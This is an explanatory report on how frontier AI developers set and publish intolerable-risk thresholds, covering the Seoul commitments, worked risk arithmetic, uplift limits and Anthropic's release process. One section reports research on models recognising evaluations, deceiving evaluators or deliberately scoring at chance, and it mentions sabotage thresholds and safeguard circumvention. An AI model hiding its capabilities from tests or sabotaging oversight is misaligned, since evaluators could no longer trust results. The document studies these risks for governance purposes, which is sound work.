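# How Published Intolerable-Risk Thresholds Are Used to Govern Frontier AI

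## What an intolerable-risk threshold is and who promised to publish one

An intolerable-risk threshold is a stated point at which a severe risk from an artificial intelligence (AI) model is unacceptable unless the developer adequately reduces it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published one for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can meaningfully help novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 allowed. OpenAI's policy is not to deploy such a model until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risk. The wording comes from the second version of OpenAI's framework, excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

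If OpenAI's staff test a new model and conclude that it does help novices in this way, they can still release it once they judge their safeguards sufficient. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what users ask, and limit who gets access. If these safeguards fall short, they are supposed to hold the model back. OpenAI has also set a higher threshold, called "Critical", for models that could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. At that level the company requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

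Other developers set similar thresholds. Anthropic's, as METR quotes it, concerns models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It observed in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that most published biological thresholds are slight variations on one criterion: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have.

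Developers set out their thresholds in a safety framework, a published document that also describes what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. The frameworks apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 10,000 deaths both give an expected 0.01 deaths, though a society might well accept the first and refuse the second. Risk in this sense is hard to measure for AI, so developers and legislators often set limits on something easier to observe. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish compute, capability and risk thresholds and argue that each suits a different purpose.

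A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, and places stricter duties on its developer. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report to the government on models above a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

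Compute is attractive because developers can measure it easily and forecast it before training begins, but it is only loosely linked to danger. More compute has so far tended to produce more capable models, but the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites recent progress in algorithms as a reason to treat it as an imperfect proxy. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that there is no standardised method for measuring compute. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide whether a given model is safe enough to release.

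A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, used as a proxy for risk. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is an example. Koessler and colleagues consider capabilities a better guide to risk than compute and easier to evaluate than risk itself, which makes them a practical trigger for safeguards. When tests show that a model has the capability, the developer must add safeguards before going further. But capabilities alone may miss how people will use a system after its release, as the Frontier Model Forum notes in the same brief. Every capability threshold also involves a judgement about risk, which is usually unstated. A company that sets its threshold at "meaningful" help to a novice has decided that some smaller amount of help is acceptable, but has not said how many additional attacks, or what chance of one, it has accepted as a result.

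A risk threshold states the limit on harm directly. Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points. Civil aviation uses actual numbers. Under US guidance, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Risk thresholds are the most principled of the three because they address what people care about, but they are also the least usable at present because estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

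Some thresholds only partly fit this scheme. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to low-skilled actors, and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario leading to one of them. The Forum calls this an outcome-based threshold. It specifies the harm, as a risk threshold would, but not its probability.

There is also disagreement about which harms should count as intolerable risks. By METR's count, company frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Raman and colleagues want a wider definition that includes large-scale discrimination, economic disruption and the erosion of social norms. They argue that a narrow focus on misuse of advanced capabilities neglects harms from models already in use. Companies have mostly kept to the narrower list, which has the practical advantage that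 it is easier to describe a test for help with a pathogen than to specify when the erosion of a norm becomes intolerable.

### The two promises made in Seoul

Companies first published thresholds of this kind in 2023, before any government had asked for them. The thresholds became an international expectation at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-chaired. It followed a first summit at Bletchley Park in England.

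On 21 May the two governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a voluntary text that the policy archive AGORA reproduces in full. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework was to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how the company chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would pose such a risk. The companies also promised to define the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", and not to develop or deploy a model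 at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

Under the text, companies may define a threshold by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. They are to go ahead only if they assess that residual risk, the risk remaining after safeguards, will stay below the threshold. This makes sense for a risk threshold but fits a capability threshold badly, because refusals and monitoring do not make the underlying model less capable. In practice, developers have made safeguards compulsory once a model reaches a capability threshold, and have then judged separately, usually in vaguer terms, whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" is an example of this second judgement.

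The text ends by saying, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." This matters for anything outsiders might later do with a threshold, because neither a regulator nor the company's own staff can apply a limit that nobody can test. But the signatories did not agree on who should make the assessment. Each company assesses its own models and need only explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part. The text sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

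The following day, in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 nations and a representative of the European Union said that they planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They were concerned about models that could help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for example through deception or by copying themselves without permission. The 27 nations included the United States but not China.

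Raman and colleagues took the statement as a sign that governments were ready to challenge limits that industry had set for itself. The UK government also presented it as a step forward, in a press release headed *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. But the ministers stated only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit, which did not commit anyone to adopting a threshold or even finishing a proposal.

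### Who has kept them

Four more companies have joined since Seoul, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, all from signatories, nine of which contain capability thresholds. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accounts for the other eight signatories.

| What the company had published by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework with capability thresholds | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
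| A safety framework without capability thresholds | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| A different kind of document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, covers nine leading developers, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had signed and published a framework. Mistral and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, had signed but had not published one, more than a year after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba had done neither. The gap is partly geographical, since none of the twelve companies on METR's list has its headquarters in China or the European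 Union.

Publishing a document is only part of what the companies promised. Shortly after the deadline, in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 had not met every component of the commitments.

The governments have produced less. At the French summit, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) brought together experts from AI companies, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss thresholds. According to the OECD's account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants doubted that the precise probabilities used in aviation would work for a technology so new and so general in its uses, although some objected that nuclear power had also been new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. The organisers did not propose a threshold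 and finished with a list of open questions, including what to do when a model crosses one.

Governments and companies returned to the subject in 2026, again without giving numbers or definitions. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They asked members of the United Nations to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but did not say which capabilities. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government has posted. The declaration refers to the Seoul commitments and promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks",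 but contains no thresholds. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Only five of the nine governments (Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) had been among the 27 at Seoul, and the United States did not sign.

As of early December 2026, the 27 nations have not produced the common thresholds they spoke of. Individual governments have acted, and the EU's compute threshold is law, but a compute threshold selects models for scrutiny without setting how much risk is too much. Companies have mostly decided that themselves. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds but consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define them, since the risk falls on the public.

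### What publication adds to a private limit

Once a company publishes the limits it sets for its models, its own staff can apply them when deciding whether to release a model, outside assessors can test whether a model has crossed one, and regulators can hold the company to them.

Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing a limit in advance guards the developer's own decision against motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. The temptation is presumably strongest when a finished model is waiting and a competitor has just released one. A private limit offers some of this protection, but managers can change it without anyone outside noticing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that an explicit statement of tolerable risk provides a reference point, so that others can see when a company weakens it. Without one,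 the company defines acceptable risk implicitly, through the safeguards it chooses.

Publication also makes comparison possible. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 51%. The scores measure written commitments, so they do not prove how careful a company is in practice. But when one developer has already committed to a measure, its rivals find it harder to use the common excuse that the measure is impractical.

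How far anyone can hold a company to its threshold depends on the wording, and companies have done poorly at meeting the Seoul requirement that breaches be assessable. Every company in the SaferAI study scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies also used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" to keep discretion over their most consequential steps, including a pause in development. Stelling and colleagues often could not tell from the documents who would make the final decision.

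## How a threshold is derived from a level of risk

Koessler and colleagues advise companies to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then works out what a model would have to be able to do to push the risk past that level, and sets the threshold at that capability.

### From an acceptable risk to a capability

Choosing the level of risk means specifying which harms count, over what period, and how likely they are allowed to be. A limit that covers only a few scenarios should be stricter than one that covers many, because each scenario contributes only part of the total risk. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all the hazards together, which is about the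 sum of the earlier three. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning, but it would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

Regulators in other industries have mostly copied their risk levels from one another. Some have looked instead at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, and a few have weighed costs against benefits. Copying still leaves a wide range to choose from, because regulators accept yearly probabilities from one in a million to one in 100 billion for an accident that kills 1,000 people, depending on the industry and the country. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a proper cost-benefit analysis, since its benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry, though they concede this would be extremely difficult.

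The second step is to build a risk model, which describes step by step how an AI model's capability could lead to harm and, where possible, gives the likelihood of each step. For a biological attack, the steps might run from the first idea, through acquiring and growing a pathogen, to releasing it. Nobody can list every route to harm for a technology with as many uses as AI, so the authors suggest beginning with a few key scenarios.

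The company can then work backward through the risk model to find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. It can draw on records of near misses and small-scale harm, on trends, and on sensitivity analysis (changing one input at a time to see how much the result changes). That level of capability becomes the threshold. The risk model should also show which safeguards would bring the risk back under the limit. The company names these safeguards in advance, so that everyone knows what it must do when an AI model reaches the threshold.

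Most companies have done only part of this. Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers were asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, but rarely how likely it was to do so. A company that ignores likelihood may restrict a model unnecessarily, for example when the people who would misuse it have no access to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that company thresholds for cyberattacks still generally lacked probabilities, and that the few numbers they included measured other things. Magic's threshold refers to a tenfold cut in an attacker's costs, and Meta's to software flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. OpenAI proposed a doubling of an attacker's productivity on key tasks, but later removed that figure.

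### A worked example with invented numbers

The arithmetic is easier to follow with figures, all of which are invented here. Suppose that a company wants to limit the number of additional attacks, all of one kind and one severity, that succeed because of its model. The added risk per year is the product of four quantities:

*added risk = attempts per year × share of attackers who use the model × rise in their probability of success × share of misuse that gets past the safeguards*

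Suppose attackers make two attempts a year, half of the attackers use the model, the model raises their chance of success by 25 percentage points, and the safeguards stop all but 1% of the misuse. The added risk is 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 successful attacks a year, or one every 400 years. If the limit is 0.001 a year, or one every 1,000 years, the model exceeds it.

The developer can get back under the limit in two obvious ways. It can make the model less helpful to attackers, until the rise in success is only 0.10, or it can improve the safeguards until only 0.4% of misuse gets past them. The first figure is the capability threshold that follows from this limit. With the present safeguards, the developer should not release a model that raises success by more than 0.10. The second figure is the largest share of misuse that the safeguards can let through if the model raises success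 by 0.25.

Both answers depend heavily on the number of attempts.

| Attempts per year | Added risk per year | Verdict against a limit of 0.001 | Largest rise allowed if 1% of misuse gets through | Largest share of misuse allowed through if the rise is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00025 | Under | 1.00 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.0025 | Over | 0.10 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 0.025 | Over | 0.01 | 0.04% |

The model and its safeguards are the same in every row, but the verdict changes at 0.8 attempts a year. With 0.2 attempts, the model could raise the chance of success from 0% to 100% without exceeding the limit, so a capability threshold would be unnecessary. With 20, an increase of one percentage point would reach the limit. But a developer can hardly know the number of attempts. As Koessler and colleagues point out, companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments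 hold the intelligence on malicious actors.

The formula is also a simplification. It treats the number of attempts as fixed, though more people might try if a model could help them. And it multiplies averages, though the attackers who gain most from the model may not be the ones best at getting past its safeguards.

### Informing a decision without determining it

A company can use a risk limit directly or indirectly. To use it directly, the company estimates the risk before each major decision and compares the estimate with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. Most industries with risk limits use them this way. To use the limit indirectly, the company consults it only when writing its capability thresholds, much as US nuclear regulators use safety goals to decide which measures to require of power plants. Staff then test each new model's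 capabilities and do not have to estimate its risk again.

Koessler and colleagues prefer indirect use but regard direct use as an optional addition, helpful where a capability threshold is misplaced or out of date. Either use lets a company express different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Without a common unit, the company may unknowingly tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from pathogens.

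But in either case, they think risk thresholds should "inform" decisions and not "determine" them, because the estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis of a strict rule. Under such a rule, the company in the worked example would release or withhold a model according to a guess about whether there are 0.7 or 0.9 attempts a year.

Risk estimates can inform decisions in different ways. An estimate above the limit could oblige the company to commission further tests by outsiders, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the release. Under the proposal, a company could also keep a capability threshold that looks too lax by its own estimates, if the capability has substantial benefits or there is good reason to distrust the estimates. This is reasonable while the estimates are so poor, but it allows some of the motivated reasoning that fixing a limit in advance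 is supposed to prevent. A duty to notify someone with a veto seems safer, since at least one person who did not produce the estimate would see it.

### Limits on uplift and the margin of safety

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, set numerical thresholds for capabilities without first defining an acceptable level of risk. In their most detailed proposal, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model presents an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's probability of success by 25 percentage points or more at any relevant stage of an attack. The same threshold applies to ratings of how accurate or complete an attack plan is. If a study instead compares people with experts, the threshold is half the gap between novices and experts, provided this is at least 10 points.

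All of these are limits on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. In a typical uplift study, one group plans an attack using only the internet, another also has the model, and specialists score the plans. If novices score 40 out of 100 without the model and experts score 80 (invented figures again), a model that lifts novices to 60 reaches the halfway limit. If novices start at 70 and experts at 84, half the distance is only seven points, which is too little to count. The paper argues against treating every detectable gain as intolerable, partly because this would discourage developers from running tests that can detect small ones.

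Raman and colleagues had no reliable estimates of risk, so they set the 25-point limit without calculating how many attacks would follow. They chose a figure they considered conservative, roughly equivalent to a warning line that Anthropic had used for the accuracy of answers. It is hard to say how conservative the limit is, because the risk depends on the number of attempted attacks. In the worked example, a model exactly at the limit is comfortably acceptable if there are 0.2 attempts a year, but poses 25 times the acceptable risk if there are 20.

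The margin of safety between the threshold and the point where severe harm is expected is easier to defend. The paper sets the threshold at a "substantial" increase in capability rather than a "severe" one, which it equates with a novice reaching the level of an expert. Tests may not reveal everything a model can do, and attackers can get round safeguards with cleverly worded prompts or remove them by further training. For this reason, the paper would set some thresholds as if there were no safeguards. In the worked example, this would mean assuming that all misuse gets through, which would raise the added risk from 0.0025 to 0.25, or one successful attack every four years.

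Raman and colleagues think the margin is especially important for models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, or monitor how people use it, but it can't do either with downloaded copies. Users can also train an open model further on specialist material, so they want testers to do the same before release and measure the altered model's capabilities. Koessler and colleagues say more generally that the margin should grow with how serious and irreversible the harm is.

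Measurement uncertainty also calls for caution. Suppose an uplift study finds a gain of 18 points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 28. The average is below the threshold of 25, but the upper end of the interval is above it. Raman and colleagues mention both the average and the upper end as possible tests, and say that an interval which overlaps the threshold should lead to a larger study. Testing the upper end would give a developer that wants to pass a reason to recruit more participants, because small studies produce wide intervals. If only the average were tested, a developer could pass by chance with a small study.

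A final choice is the baseline against which to measure a model's risk. For dangers that already exist, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk that a model causes (its marginal risk) rather than the total. They would state this limit in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. But if a developer compares each model only with the last, and each adds 10 points of uplift, none reaches a limit of 25. After five releases, the total uplift for novices over the internet alone is 50 points. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope and warn against it most strongly for open models, which nobody can recall if the comparison proves mistaken. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids the problem by fixing the baseline at the tools available in 2021. According to Jackson and colleagues, though,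 most company frameworks compare new models with existing ones, so growing danger can come to look like normal progress.

### Telling a test from real use

All these limits depend on tests, and a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do. Raman and colleagues therefore regard a model as an intolerable risk if it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators. Methods for detecting deception directly are immature, so they suggest measuring whether the model can tell a test from real use, which it would need to do to deceive evaluators. A model that guesses will be right half the time. They set the limit at 60%, "barring strong evidence of alignment" (evidence that the model has the goals its developers intended). At that point, they say, the developer should stop scaling the model up.

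The authors call the figure preliminary and are less confident in it than in the principle. They also see a flaw, because a model sufficiently skilled at deception could deliberately answer at random and score 50% indefinitely.

Models have since exceeded 60% on several measures. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real sessions and asked which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Even a score of 0.76 implies that, with a well-chosen cut-off, a model could sort an even mix of tests and real sessions with at least 65% accuracy. In each of the three closed families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's), the newest model scored highest.

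The UK's AI Security Institute got very different results by making its tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) paired real coding sessions by the institute's staff with simulated sessions on the same kinds of task. Most models did worse than chance when asked to pick out the simulation. The best, a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The researchers describe this as near chance, but under the Berkeley proposal it would be an intolerable risk. Models recognised tests more easily when the scenario gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, probably in part because they seldom get such a chance in ordinary work.

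The wording of the question can matter as much as the test. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the same benchmark transcripts in several ways. The model labelled at most 5% of them as tests when asked about the likely motive behind the exchange, but more than 89% when asked where the exchange came from. Results also varied with the company whose model wrote the transcript, and every judge found those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use.

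Other researchers measure a model's internal activity instead of asking. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements suggesting that a model had recognised a test in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and in 16% of a set of destructive coding tasks. The rate in real conversations was under 1%. Someone who used only these signals to classify an even mix of benchmark problems and real conversations would be right about 63% of the time, but only 58% of the time if the destructive tasks replaced the benchmark problems. Even with this method, the choice of test determines which side of the threshold the model falls on.

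Developers have not stopped scaling up their models, and the fact that models have crossed the 60% line is weak evidence that they should have. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether recognising it changes their behaviour, and they could not check whether the answers were honest. More importantly, the Berkeley group chose 60% because it is clearly better than guessing. Nobody had estimated how much harm becomes likely at that score, so passing it does not show that risk has reached any particular level. The proposal also names no standard test, so people can dispute whether a given model has crossed the line. The exception for strong evidence of alignment is hard to use because much of that evidence would come from tests that the model may recognise.

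The scores are still useful as a warning about other results. If a model easily recognises a weapons test, its failure on that test is less reassuring. Li and colleagues recommend that developers report how recognisable each test is alongside the safety results. This is a more modest use of the scores than setting a limit on development, and it is easier to justify.

### How far to trust the estimates

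The main objection to deriving thresholds from risk is that nobody can estimate the risk well. Koessler and colleagues accept this, since there are few past incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare or unprecedented, and researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail. They reply that companies and regulators should improve the methods, collect data on near misses and small-scale harm, and rely on the estimates only as much as their quality allows. Several groups have since tried to quantify the risk, mostly for cyberattacks, where there is more data than for other dangers.

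The most detailed attempt so far comes from a team led by SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built risk models for nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable attackers. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general procedure. Each risk model has four inputs:

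- the number of attackers
- the number of attempts each makes in a year
- the probability that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from a successful attack

The team first estimated these inputs for attacks made without AI, using threat intelligence and past cases. It then linked them to AI models' scores on two sets of hacking tasks. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each input would change as models solved harder tasks. They discussed their differences and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human specialist checked the results. A computer simulation drew repeatedly from the estimates to give a range for the total damage.

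With the AI models of late 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for ransomware attacks on large companies and for top-level espionage, but the researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline had. Human and simulated experts could be compared on the scenario of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, where their estimates of how much AI increases the total risk differed by more than a factor of ten. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at present. They also left safeguards out of the calculation because they judge that determined attackers can currently get round them.

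The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they do, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities. Uplift studies can measure a rise in the probability of success, but deriving a threshold from a limit on total harm also requires estimates of the quantities that experts know least about, as in the earlier example of 0.2 or 20 attempts a year.

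In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) convert different companies' thresholds into a common unit with a similar calculation. They multiply the volume of attacks, the probability of success and the harm per success, then adjust for how the developer releases the model. Access through a public online service counts as 1, restricted access as less, and open weights possibly as more. The adjustment quantifies the stricter treatment of open models that Raman and colleagues ask for, but there is little evidence yet on what the number should be.

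They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that increased this cost by 1% would add $5 billion a year by the central estimate, and between $1 billion and $10 billion across the interval. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, so a threshold based on reported losses would start from a figure about 30 times smaller. The authors chose the remaining inputs themselves, for illustration, and like Koessler and colleagues, they say the calculation does not determine whether to release a model. They found too little evidence on biological weapons to support any number, which is a serious gap because these weapons are among the dangers that company thresholds most often cover.

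Jackson and colleagues hope to make better use of uncertain evidence with Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked variables in which new information about one changes the estimated probabilities of the others. Murray and colleagues built their risk models this way. In a network for phishing, a test showing that an AI model writes more convincing messages would raise the estimated chance that a victim responds, and therefore the expected losses. Analysts could track the risk as it approached a limit, whereas a yes-or-no capability threshold shows only whether a model has crossed it. However, the method cannot supply missing data, and Jackson and colleagues describe how to build thresholds without providing a finished one.

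None of this work yet supports a limit that a company could apply mechanically, but it does help people identify what they disagree about. Two experts who dispute whether a model is "too dangerous" may find that they agree about what it can do and disagree only about how many people would try to misuse it. A government might have intelligence relevant to that question.

### Low estimates and hidden value judgements

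Even good methods could be abused. If a product's release depends on a company's risk estimate, the company has a reason to make that estimate low. In the worked example, reducing each of the four inputs by a quarter lowers the added risk from 0.0025 to about 0.0008, which is under the limit, and the inputs are so uncertain that it would be hard to show that any of the new figures was wrong. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or require more, and more varied, outside assessors. A company could also assign each stage of the risk to a different assessor, so that one estimates only the chance of acquiring a pathogen, for example, and another the chance of releasing it.

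Splitting the work among several assessors would make it harder for any one of them to steer the total estimate. This helps less if the company chooses all the assessors or gives them all the same optimistic assumptions. Having a regulator check the estimate is the stronger remedy but also the most expensive, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to produce their own estimates.

A remaining objection is that thresholds present a political choice as a technical one. In a short blog post, *The Threshold Problem*, Freese (2026) complains that thresholds "make messy questions look technical". Somebody must decide how much danger other people should live with, and that person may have billions invested in going ahead. A probability also leaves out who gains if all goes well and who suffers if it does not.

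Koessler and colleagues largely agree that setting a level is difficult, because it involves judgements about the value of a life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be when little is known. They reply that companies already make these judgements, without stating them, whenever they release a model, and that the difficulty is a reason to begin the public discussion early. This is persuasive up to a point, since an explicit limit of 0.001 gives critics something specific to dispute and "meaningful" help does not. But the calculation does not show whether 0.001 is right. Under a limit of 0.003, the model in the worked example would have passed unchanged. The choice between the two limits depends on how much risk people are prepared to take and who has the authority to decide for them.

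## How a developer uses its thresholds to decide on a release

A threshold affects a release only if somebody tests the model, compares the results with the threshold and acts on the comparison. Anthropic has published enough about these steps for outsiders to see how it carries them out for its Claude models. With each major model it issues a system card, a report on how staff tested the model and what risks they found. Its safety framework describes who decides what to do about those risks.

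### Four thresholds and what follows from each

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. For each of the policy's four thresholds, the company lists its own plans and what it thinks every frontier developer should be able to show.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends that every frontier developer show |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons: the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and deploy chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025 | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
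| New weapons: the model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | Extend the same protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes | The same for well-funded groups, which probably requires much stronger security |
| Sabotage: people rely heavily on the model and it could plausibly do lasting, dangerous damage | Publish an account of the model's abilities, its behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | The model will not carry out such sabotage |
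| Automated research: the model can replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects, and improve its tests of alignment and safeguards | Neither state-backed users nor company insiders gain significant help in causing a catastrophe, and the model is unlikely to cause one itself |

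Anthropic does not promise to meet the recommendations in the right-hand column. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic still makes a conditional version of that promise, but only for models past the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Crossing either of the weapons thresholds calls for safeguards but does not by itself oblige the company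 to delay a model. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

The automated-research threshold is also the only one with numbers in its definition. Doubling the pace of progress means achieving in one year what would normally take two. Suppose developers usually increase the effective computing power behind their models ninefold in a year, threefold from more hardware and threefold from better algorithms. At double the pace, they would increase it 81-fold in a year (9 × 9). The baseline is the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and AI must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the acceleration.

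### From the first test to the final signature

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all the models it has released and on the riskiest ones it uses internally. It must also analyse a new release separately if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same within 30 days for a model that only staff use if it determines that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

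Staff start testing the model before training ends. They test several snapshots, including a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals, because refusals would hide the model's capabilities. For automated tests, they report the highest score from any snapshot. They also state what result they would consider notable on each test. They then weigh all the evidence, rather than relying on any single score, and write down whether they believe the model has crossed the threshold.

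Anthropic sometimes cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. From October 2024, its policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, so doubt counted against the model. The current version requires only a discussion of whether Anthropic believes the model has crossed the threshold. In practice, for the threshold on known weapons, the company still applies the safeguards when it cannot be confident that a model falls short.

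Anthropic took a similar approach to automated research in February 2026. Its policy at the time required a written case about the risk of sabotage for any model past a research threshold. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a report on sabotage risk anyway. When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, acting as if it has is sensible if the required response is a report or a filter, but has much greater drawbacks if the response is a delay.

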